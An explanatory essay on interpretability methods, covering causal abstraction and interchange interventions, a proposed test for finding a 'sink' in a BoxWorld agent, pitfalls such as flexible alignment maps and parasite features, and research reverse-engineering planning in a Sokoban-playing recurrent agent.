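*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose we guess that the network's algorithm is to compute an intermediate value, $S = x + y$, and then add $z$. We also need to guess where the network stores $S$, say in a group of neurons $L$.

To test both guesses, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity of $L$. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite $L$ with the recorded activity. If $L$ holds $x + y$, the network should now add 9 to 3 and output 12. If $L$ held only the first digit, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the total of all three digits, the output would be 15. If the network ignored $L$, the output would still be 6.

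This kind of patching is called an interchange intervention. It has a stricter standard of success than ordinary patching, because the algorithm fixes the correct output in advance. Let $N_{L \leftarrow w}(u)$ be the network's output on input $u$ when $L$ has the activity it would have on another input, $w$. Let $A_{S \leftarrow w}(u)$ be the algorithm's output on $u$ when $S$ has the value it would have on $w$. The hypothesis requires

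$$N_{L \leftarrow w}(u) = A_{S \leftarrow w}(u)$$

for every pair of inputs $u$ and $w$. If this works for all the algorithm's variables, separately and together, the algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. In other words, we can divide the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and perhaps some left over, so that intervening on a group has the same effect as intervening on its variable.

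As with a homomorphism, two routes must lead to the same result, but here they must do so when we intervene as well as in ordinary play. This rules out the trivial match in which every state of the strategy corresponds to the same pattern of activity. Swapping identical patterns can't change the network's output, so the match fails whenever swapping the corresponding states would change the strategy's output.

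A network may also spread a variable over many neurons that it uses for other things. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines *distributed* interchange interventions, which allow for this, as part of a general theory. The experimenter translates the activity into new coordinates with a reversible function called an alignment map, swaps some of those coordinates, and translates the result back. For example, if a network stores $S$ along the diagonal between two neurons' axes, neither neuron holds $S$ by itself, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a coordinate that does.

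Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried the original method on networks that classify how two sentences are logically related. The sentences contained many quantifiers and negations, and a known logical algorithm had produced the correct answers. A network based on BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. Using interventions, the researchers found that the BERT network partially realised the algorithm's causal structure, but they found no such structure in the LSTM.

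### Measuring a partial match

Since trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the right output:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of swaps with } N_{L \leftarrow w}(u) = A_{S \leftarrow w}(u)}{\text{number of swaps tested}}$$

This number needs a baseline. Suppose the strategy requires the same move before and after 80% of the swaps. If the agent normally makes the required move, overwriting neurons that have no effect on its play would still score 80%. In BoxWorld, counting only the swaps that should change which box the agent opens next would be more informative.

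### Information that a network doesn't use

Training a probe to read the sink would be simpler, but a probe can find information that the network never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but has no connections to anything later in the network. The neuron has no effect on the model's behavior, yet a probe could read the subject's gender from it perfectly.

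There is no reason to expect such a neuron in a real network, but real networks often carry information forward without using it. In the adding network, $L$'s activity might correlate with $z$, so a probe could recover $z$ from it. Swapping in $L$'s activity from (4, 5, 6) would still give 12, which shows that $L$ contributes only $x + y$.

Another problem with a flexible probe is that it can compute the answer itself. The input contains every colour on a BoxWorld board, and the entities retain much of that information. A powerful enough probe could learn to identify the sink by comparing the colours, even if the agent never compares them.

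### A test with two boards

Clift and colleagues don't describe an interchange intervention for bridge BoxWorld, so the test below is a new proposal and has no results yet. It uses the familiar board with loose keys $A$ and $D$, and a second board on which $C$ and $E$ swap roles.

| | Board 1 | Board 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that both boards share | $A \multimap B$, $B \multimap C$, $B \multimap E$ | $A \multimap B$, $B \multimap C$, $B \multimap E$ |
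| Other boxes | $D \multimap E$, $E \multimap F$ | $D \multimap C$, $C \multimap F$ |
| Keys the Gem needs | $C$ and $F$ | $E$ and $F$ |
| Source | $B \multimap C$ and $B \multimap E$ | $B \multimap C$ and $B \multimap E$ |
| Sink | $D \multimap E$ and $B \multimap E$ | $D \multimap C$ and $B \multimap C$ |
| Bridge | $B \multimap E$ | $B \multimap C$ |

To make board 2, it's better to leave $B \multimap C$ and $B \multimap E$ where they are and recolour three other tiles: the key in $D \multimap E$, the lock on $E \multimap F$, and the Gem's $C$ lock. Recolouring every $C$ tile as $E$ and every $E$ tile as $C$ would leave the bridge at the same place on the grid. An agent that followed the strategy but stored the sink as a pair of positions would then have the same sink on both boards, and the swap would do nothing.

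Suppose the player on board 1 has opened $A \multimap B$, holds the $B$ key, and hasn't touched the lower path. The right box to open is $B \multimap C$. We replace only the activity that supposedly holds the sink with the corresponding activity from board 2. An agent that combines the two pairs now has the source $\{B \multimap C,\ B \multimap E\}$ and the sink $\{D \multimap C,\ B \multimap C\}$. The only box in both is $B \multimap C$, so the agent should avoid it and open $B \multimap E$, which is the real bridge on board 1.

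The agent would lose, but its moves would make sense only if it had drawn the right conclusion from a false premise. Random damage to a network might make the agent play badly, but is unlikely to send the player to the bridge on board after board while leaving the rest of the agent's play intact.

The agent has no memory, so we have to repeat the swap at every step until the player opens a box. This is easy because we only have to recolour three tiles in the current image, run the network on the result, and copy the relevant activity. The two virtual entities after the first pass are a natural place to start, because the 2-simplicial head combines exactly those two. In the simplest case, one would hold the source and the other the sink.

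Now suppose the agent uses a shortcut. Whenever it has a choice of boxes, it opens the one whose key fits the Gem. This gives the right move on both boards, but fails if the bridge is $A \multimap F$, because $F$ fits the Gem and $B$ doesn't. This agent has no sink to swap, but the test can still succeed. If our search for the sink picks out neurons that hold the Gem's colours, swapping them will send the player to $B \multimap E$, because the Gem on board 2 needs $E$.

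We can check for this by copying activity from boards on which we recoloured only some of the three tiles. The table shows what the player on board 1 should do under each of three rules if the swapped neurons hold the facts that rule uses (the sink, the Gem's colours, or the number of tiles of each colour).

| Tiles recoloured on the other board | Source and sink | Key that fits the Gem | Exactly three appearances |
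|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Opens $B \multimap E$ | Opens $B \multimap E$ | Opens $B \multimap E$ |
| Only the two on the lower path | Opens $B \multimap E$ | Opens $B \multimap C$ | Guesses |
| Only the Gem's lock | Opens $B \multimap C$ | Opens $B \multimap E$ | Guesses |

The partly recoloured boards break the pattern of the training boards, so a failed swap from one of them is weaker evidence than a failed swap from board 2. A rule based on *at least* three appearances also agrees with source and sink in every row, and excluding it would require the copied box described earlier. An agent that always finishes the lower path first doesn't need a sink, so the swap shouldn't shift its choice either way.

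### Whether a rock implements every automaton

The two-board test requires us to choose which activity counts as the sink. The more freedom we have in that choice, the less passing the test means. Philosophers had a similar problem in deciding when a physical object carries out a computation, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the connection between the two problems.

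An early answer was that an object carries out a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that both go through the same series. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is trivial. With suitable labels, a rock could match any automaton, which is a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose an automaton goes through state 1, state 2, state 1 and state 2. A rock changes slightly from second to second, so we can label its physical condition "state 1" in the first and third seconds and "state 2" in the second and fourth. Under these labels, the rock has gone through the same series as the automaton.

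David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation requires a matching causal structure, including what would have happened if the object had been in a different state, and not just a series of matching labels. The rock fails this test because nothing in it would have followed the automaton's rules from a different starting state. Chalmers also used automata whose states have several components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the object. Interchange interventions apply the same idea to neural networks by setting one part of the network to a value it wouldn't otherwise have had.

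### Any algorithm can match any network

Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock, but they are not enough for neural networks if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then a distributed abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs:

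1. The set of possible inputs is countable.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers come in a suitable order, to fit all the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a map built with perfect knowledge of the network can recover the whole input from the network's activity, and therefore compute the value of every variable in the algorithm. The third means that the map can turn the swapped values into activity that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore perform the algorithm's computation, while the network only has to preserve its input and produce outputs that depend on its activity.

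Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example in which a map identifies a step that never happened. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. The natural algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. A circuit could instead check only the first pair and compute the answer from all four objects in a single step. A map can define "the second pair is the same" as "the result for the first pair agrees with the answer". That definition is correct on every input, so by this standard the circuit implements the natural algorithm. But some interventions become awkward. To change the result for the first pair alone, we have to rewire the circuit so that its answer depends only on the second pair.

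The same thing could happen in BoxWorld. Suppose an agent finds the bridge by counting colours and never looks for a sink. The sink's shared key colour is always the colour of the key in the bridge, so a flexible map could derive the sink from the bridge and make it look as if the network had found one.

The theorem may not cover the whole simplicial agent, because two different boards could produce the same activity after the pooling step, which would violate the second assumption. But anyone looking for a sink would probably start with the attention layers, which come before the pooling, so the worry still applies there.

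Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs, using lists of four numbers as the objects. With rotations as alignment maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work, which seemed to show where the network stores its two comparisons. That pattern disappeared with a flexible map, itself a reversible neural network, which gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

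Another experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm notes the order of the names and uses it to choose the recipient. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the flexible maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with perfect accuracy. Untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover. The maps themselves had probably learned the task.

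Interchange accuracy alone is poor evidence when the map is very flexible. If a reversible neural network found a sink in the simplicial agent with 95% accuracy, we would first want to know how well the same method worked on an agent with random weights.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Ambiguity can remain even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied small networks trained on logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They searched each network for circuits, or sub-networks, that compute XOR by themselves, and found many that do so perfectly. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations of what it does.

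Here, two explanations are incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same way but propose different computations. They may describe different algorithms, or they may place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Many incompatible explanations passed strict causal tests.

This is a different problem from the one that Sutter, Minder and colleagues found. A flexible map can match a network to an unrelated algorithm, whereas Méloux and colleagues' explanations all come from sub-networks that compute XOR, and the evidence fits more than one of them. For BoxWorld, it would be a mistake to test only source and sink and stop as soon as the test succeeds. We should also look for colour counting and other rivals, using equally flexible maps, on boards where the rules predict different moves. If two rules pass every test we can think of, we may be able to conclude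 that the agent computes which box is the bridge, but not how it does so.

### How far restrictions help

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a rotation was enough to find the natural algorithm in a network trained on the two-pair task, although no direct grouping of neurons worked. They suggest the restriction is plausible because later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

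But a network may not store everything in this form. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat series of symbols, that use a vector's direction to record which symbol occurred and its size to record where. A search restricted to rotations could miss a variable like that. A more flexible map may find it, but might also invent structure the network doesn't have. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers had the same argument about how complex probes should be and never settled it.

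Comparing the trained network with an untrained one avoids some of this difficulty. In the Pythia experiments, simpler and simpler maps were sufficient as training went on, so training evidently made the algorithm's variables easier to find. For the simplicial agent, we could fit the same kind of map to the trained agent and to a copy with random weights, and treat only the difference in accuracy as evidence. This would keep us from crediting the agent with accuracy that the map can also reach with random weights, though it wouldn't tell us how complex the map should be.

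Testing the map on new inputs seems more promising. Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. Accuracy was low, as we'd expect if the map had memorised facts about the names in its training data. But the new inputs have to differ in a relevant way, because in their main experiments flexible maps worked well on unseen examples of the same kind.

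Geiger, Harding and Icard give a philosophical reason for this sort of test. They're willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can find in it. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation, because a good explanation should help us predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a child can decide whether two pairs of shapes or faces match. If the child really compares the pairs, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we'd expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. They also cite work on language models in which variables found with linear maps helped predict behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

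I find this reply convincing, and it suggests a reasonable procedure for BoxWorld. We could fit the map on some colours and puzzle types, then, without changing it, run the two-board test on other colours and types and on boards with a reversed bridge or a copied box. A map that had only memorised its training boards would probably fail. But the procedure can't distinguish between two rules that predict the same moves on every board we test, and it might not detect a map that links two real but unrelated parts of the network.

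### When a successful patch is misleading

A patch can produce exactly the predicted behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in 2023, starting a debate that Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise.

To see how the illusion works, imagine a layer with two neurons. The first is −1 when the sink's key colour is $E$ and +1 when it is $C$, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in normal play, but if we force it to +1, the player walks to $B \multimap E$. The layer's activity is $(-1, 0)$ on board 1 and $(1, 0)$ on board 2. Suppose our alignment map picks out the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$, and we swap only the part of the activity along it:

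$$(-1, 0) - \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = (0, 1)$$

The second neuron is now active, so the player heads for $B \multimap E$, just as the two-board test predicts. But the agent never uses the sink. In this example, we could find the mistake by swapping the whole layer, which gives $(1, 0)$ and has no effect on the player.

Makelov and colleagues considered such patches unfaithful because they rely on directions that have no effect on the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. (Geiger co-wrote both papers.) Suppose the two neurons were normally $(-1, -1)$ on board 1 and $(1, 1)$ on board 2, and later layers read only the second. The same diagonal swap would then change both the ignored neuron and the one the agent uses to distinguish the boards.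 The reply seems right to me, so changing an ignored direction isn't enough to show that a patch is misleading. In the illusory case, the stronger evidence is that the second neuron is always 0 in normal play.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then showed that a patch can mislead even if both directions are active in normal use. They call the result a parasite feature, which links a direction that separates inputs by some fact to an unrelated direction that controls the output. They proved that a linear map can make this link whenever the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated clusters along the first direction and the second controls the output strongly enough. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

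They demonstrated it with a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, they found a "feature" in a Pythia model that seemed to implement this rule. Swapping this feature between sentences made a singular verb more or less likely according to the subject's gender.

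That rule is implausible, but the same method also found a plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does this too, replacing its carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't find such a variable in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The slightly more flexible map could, and swapping the variable it found had the predicted effect much more often than swaps based on rotations alone.

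Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So the dimensions could control the answer, but the model could add almost as well without them. In a plot of the two dimensions, the direction that separated problems with a carry from problems without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For subject-verb number agreement, the two directions could line up. The model may still store a real carry variable in some other form, but the successful swaps were not good evidence of one.

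The two-board test is open to the same mistake. One direction in the agent's activity might record the repeated key colour, and another might steer the player between the two boxes with $B$ locks, without the agent using the first to set the second. A linear map could still connect the two directions, and the partly recoloured boards wouldn't show that the agent doesn't use this connection, because the map's output would depend on the correct fact.

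We should therefore ablate the supposed sink activity after a successful swap. If the agent relies on a source and a sink, it should now choose between $B \multimap C$ and $B \multimap E$ roughly at random, but still collect keys and win boards without a bridge. If it keeps avoiding the bridge, it probably doesn't rely on that activity in normal play. It might also have a second way of finding the bridge, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues warn that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. To check, we would have to find the second method and remove both at once.

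## A Sokoban agent whose planning was traced

Researchers have run several of these tests on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Like the BoxWorld agents, it learned from reward alone, and it had no built-in planning algorithm. Researchers claim to have found much of the agent's procedure, and it is probably the closest such case to Clift and colleagues' question.

### Boxes that the player can't pull

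A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with equal numbers of boxes and targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free, and the player wins when every box is on a target.

The player can push a box but not pull it. A box in a corner can therefore never be moved, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but can't leave it, so the player has lost if that box needs a target elsewhere. As with the bridge, the losing push may look harmless, and the player can go on moving long afterwards. Sokoban in general is also PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that it's as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

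Most of the experiments use Boxoban, a public collection of levels. Each level has four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge. The agent gets +10 for finishing a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off again, and a small penalty for every step. The "medium" levels are ones that a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the "hard" levels are ones that a stronger network failed to solve in ten.

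### A network that repeats its computation

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent's design, a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. "Model-free" means that the agent has no explicit simulator of the game for trying out moves.

Each layer of the DRC stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. The layer updates each number using the 3-by-3 neighbourhood around it and a small table of learned weights called a kernel. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board, and learned gates control how much new information each channel takes in. The usual version has three layers, for a total of 96 channels, and runs all three layers three times before every move. A final set of ordinary layers turns the result into a choice of direction.

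The DRC's stored numbers carry over from one move to the next, so it can spread a long computation over several moves, whereas Clift and colleagues' agents had to start from scratch at every step.

Guez and colleagues chose to look for planning in the agent's behaviour rather than define it by what happens inside the agent. They tested whether it could cope with new layouts, learn from few examples and make good use of extra time. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new unfiltered levels, compared with 96% for the next-best network. Its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four. In BoxWorld, it solved about 80% of levels at a stage of training when Zambaldi and colleagues' relational agent solved fewer than 10%.

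In the most interesting of the three tests, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more computation but no new information. It then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve. Researchers at FAR.AI later trained a copy of the DRC, and six extra steps raised its solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) describes a level that the agent solves with the extra steps but makes unsolvable without them.

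The agent also learned to gain time. In many levels it walks in a circle before touching a box, although each step lowers its reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, suspected that this gives the network time to compute. If so, giving it extra time should make the circling unnecessary. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. They also trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. These agents replaced much of their circling with standing still, while the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same.

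The agent plays better with extra time to compute and has learned to take that time, but this doesn't yet show that it plans. Information in the DRC mostly travels one square per layer, and a network that needs several rounds just to spread information across the board would also play better after a pause.

### Reading future moves from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and having them influence what the agent does.

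The researchers trained probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. In both cases the answer is up, down, left, right or never, and the correct answer depends on what the agent does in the rest of the episode.

The probes were too simple to compute a route themselves. Each had 160 weights and took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at one square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they used an F1 score that counts all five answers equally. The probes scored far higher than similar probes that took the raw board as input. Probes given a 3-by-3 patch of activity did hardly better than those given a single square, so the network seems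 to store each fact at the square it concerns.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC around the same time, using activity from all three layers. On hard levels, the probes had F1 scores of 86.4% for the boxes and 72.3% for the player. The box probe predicted more than 90% of pushes correctly even 50 steps ahead.

The raw board is a fairly weak baseline because one square contains almost no information about a route, so any network that mixes information from different squares should do better. Results from training are more convincing. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million of its first 50 million training steps and probed each copy. The better the probes did on a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given five steps to stand still. If the probes were only detecting that the architecture mixes information, we would have no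 reason to expect their success to grow along with this ability.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also improved with time. While the agent stood still for five steps, it ran its layers 15 times, and the F1 score rose over those rounds.

In some episodes the arrows spread forward from a box, in others backward from a target, and often several routes grew at once. Sometimes a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent's method resembles bidirectional search, which explores from the start and the goal together until the two searches meet. This is often faster than searching from one end, because two short searches usually cover fewer possibilities than one long one. But the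 pictures are selected examples, which Bush and colleagues call qualitative evidence, so at this stage bidirectional search was still a hypothesis, much like an interpretation of an attention plot.

### Overwriting a plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses the information the probes decode. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. While it played, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

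| Route and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. These levels have only two sensible routes, so an edit may send the agent down the longer one just by disrupting the shorter one. The result for boxes in the first layer (56.2% against 31.5%) is therefore modest. The gap in the third layer is too large to explain this way.

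Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder version on ordinary hard levels by changing the direction stored at the current square. The box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box immediately. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if at least one of the three other directions worked without trapping the box. Edits to the player's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. If the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

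These experiments give good evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it, but they don't show how it finds one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues leaned, with low confidence, towards the view that the DRC doesn't search, in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They had failed to find a probe for the value of a plan, and the extra time a level needed didn't correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

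### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, moved from probes to the network's weights and reached a different conclusion. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many, which they call path channels, store the plan directly. High activity in a "push right" channel at a square means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right.

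Suppose a box is on the third square of an empty row and a target is on the sixth. The first layers that process the image activate the "push right" channel at square 3, where the box is, and at square 5, from which a push would put the box on the target. Kernels then extend the path from both ends. One copies activity from square 3 forward to square 4, because a box pushed right from 3 arrives at 4. Another copies activity from square 5 back to square 4, because a push from 4 moves the box to 5. The channel is now active at squares 3, 4 and 5, which completes the plan to push the box right from each of them.

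Taufeeque and colleagues call these plan extension kernels. Some continue a path in a straight line, and weaker ones add a turn. The following rule is a simplified illustration of how they work together. It covers only the channels for "right", $R$, and "down", $D$, and leaves out the layers and gates:

$$R'(x) = f\big(R(x) + s\,[R(x_{\text{left}}) + R(x_{\text{right}})] + t\,[D(x_{\text{above}}) + D(x_{\text{right}})] - c\,D(x) - w(x)\big)$$

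Here $R'(x)$ is the new activity at square $x$, the subscripts mark its neighbours, and $f$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. The term with $s$ extends straight paths in both directions. The term with $t$, where $t < s$, adds turns. For example, a box pushed down from the square above arrives at $x$, where the player could push it right. The last two terms make different directions compete at the same square and put negative activity at walls.

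The network can abandon a blocked path because walls produce negative activity. Under the rule above, negative activity at one square reduces the activity at its neighbours, so it spreads back along the path through the same kernels that built the path. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing back from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, because the kernels for straight lines are stronger, and eventually hit a wall. Negative activity from the wall then weakened the path until the alternative at the junction took over, which led to the solution. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and its plan went straight through the wall.

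Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this edit on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in the channels for imminent ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative activity having other uses in the channels for imminent moves.

One of those uses is choosing between two open paths. If a box could go right and then down, or down and then right, both paths may appear at first. The "right" and "down" channels reduce each other's activity at the box's square, so a small advantage for one soon grows until the other disappears. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they removed the kernels connecting the two directions in a level with two equally good paths, both paths stayed active.

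The network also has to store plans in which two boxes cross the same square at different times and in different directions. It uses short-term channels for moves in roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps away. Until the first box has crossed, its direction keeps the second box's direction out of the short-term channels. The second direction then moves there from the long-term channels.

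Finally, the network turns the boxes' paths into moves for the player. It copies each path to the channels for the player's moves, shifting it by one square because the player stands behind the box. Other kernels connect the player to the box. Four channels then isolate the next move at the player's square, and four more spread it over the whole board for the output layers to read.

### Testing the account

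To check what the channels do, Taufeeque and colleagues edited them in 10,000 situations and counted how often they could make the agent switch to a move they had chosen.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Paths of boxes and player | 88.1% |
| Paths of boxes only | 86.3% |
| Path of player only | 53.2% |
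| Box direction, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Player direction, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

We learn little about planning from the first two results, because those channels come just before the output, where almost any agent must represent its next move. The path channels are more relevant, and they are much better than the old probe for the player's direction and slightly better for the boxes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it, which is the usual weakness of probes.

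They also tested where the network keeps its long-term plan. They replaced the activity in some channels with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, which removed anything it had worked out earlier. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since doing this to only 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

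Perhaps the most impressive test used larger levels. The DRC's output layers accept only 10-by-10 boards, but in 2024 the team had replaced them with a small probe that works at any size. The agent could then solve a long zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 by 15, but failed on anything larger, even with unlimited thinking steps. According to the account of the kernels, activity fades a little with each extension, so it disappears before a very long path is complete. If that is right, strengthening the kernels should help, and multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2, with no retraining, did allow the agent to solve zigzags on boards up to 25 by 25. On still larger boards, stronger multiplication could make the activity chaotic.

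The account identified a specific weakness in the agent and a change that would fix it, and the change worked on boards much larger than those in training. A flexible map can't easily provide this kind of support. The case also shows how an agent can fail on a larger puzzle while its method stays the same.

The method also seems stable across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies from different random starting points. All four developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. In the original run, that competition appeared within the first 1% of training.

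Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The earlier subtitle included the phrase "a transition model and value function", but the new one refers only to a mechanistic description of planning. Their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, refer to "sort of a value function", which describes the evidence better than the earlier subtitle did.

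A lot remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They describe these channels as not very useful in one place, but elsewhere write that they are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. The clear patterns shown for the extension kernels are averages, and most of the individual kernels for pushing a box down don't show the ideal pattern. The agent also sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another, and then returns to the first, but the account doesn't explain when it switches. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the player by one square, sometimes changes which plan the agent follows, even when the change seems irrelevant.

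One could write the known rules as a program and compare its play with the agent's. The known rules don't yet include one for deciding which box to push next, so the program could predict the routes of boxes much better than it could predict a whole game.

### How close the method is to bidirectional search

The network's planning is best described as bidirectional search, as Bush and colleagues had guessed. The network extends paths from both ends until they join in the middle, its kernels encode where a push takes a box, and it replaces blocked paths with alternatives. This also resolves much of the doubt from 2024. The network does develop competing partial plans and choose between them, but it has no separate number for each plan's value. The strength of a path serves as its value, and that strength is spread over the squares of the path, so a probe for a single value could easily miss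 it.

The DRC differs from the textbook algorithm in two important ways. The first is how it chooses between paths. A standard search for the shortest solution adds up the length of each path. The DRC usually picks short paths too, but only because they tend to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished paths already in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, which arrived with stronger activity. When they changed the start so that the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter path.

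The other difference matters more for correctness. A textbook Sokoban search works with positions of the whole board, so it tracks where every box is after each push, whereas the DRC handles each box separately. Good paths for the individual boxes may not form a solution, because the boxes can block each other. Suppose two boxes have to reach two targets, one behind the other at the end of a narrow corridor. Each box has a good path to the nearer target, but if the first box stops there, the second can never reach the far one.

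The agent does avoid some mistakes of this kind. In levels that it solved only when given extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The extra time let it find a less greedy solution, but nobody has traced how it coordinates the boxes.

By Clift and colleagues' standard, the agent matches part of a strategy well. The rule "extend the path by one square, and give it up if it hits a wall" can be written down and checked. Its states correspond to activity in particular channels and its steps to particular kernels, and changing that activity changes the agent's moves as expected. This is a reasonable approximate homomorphic image of a method for finding a route for one box, which is much more than anyone has reported for the simplicial agent.

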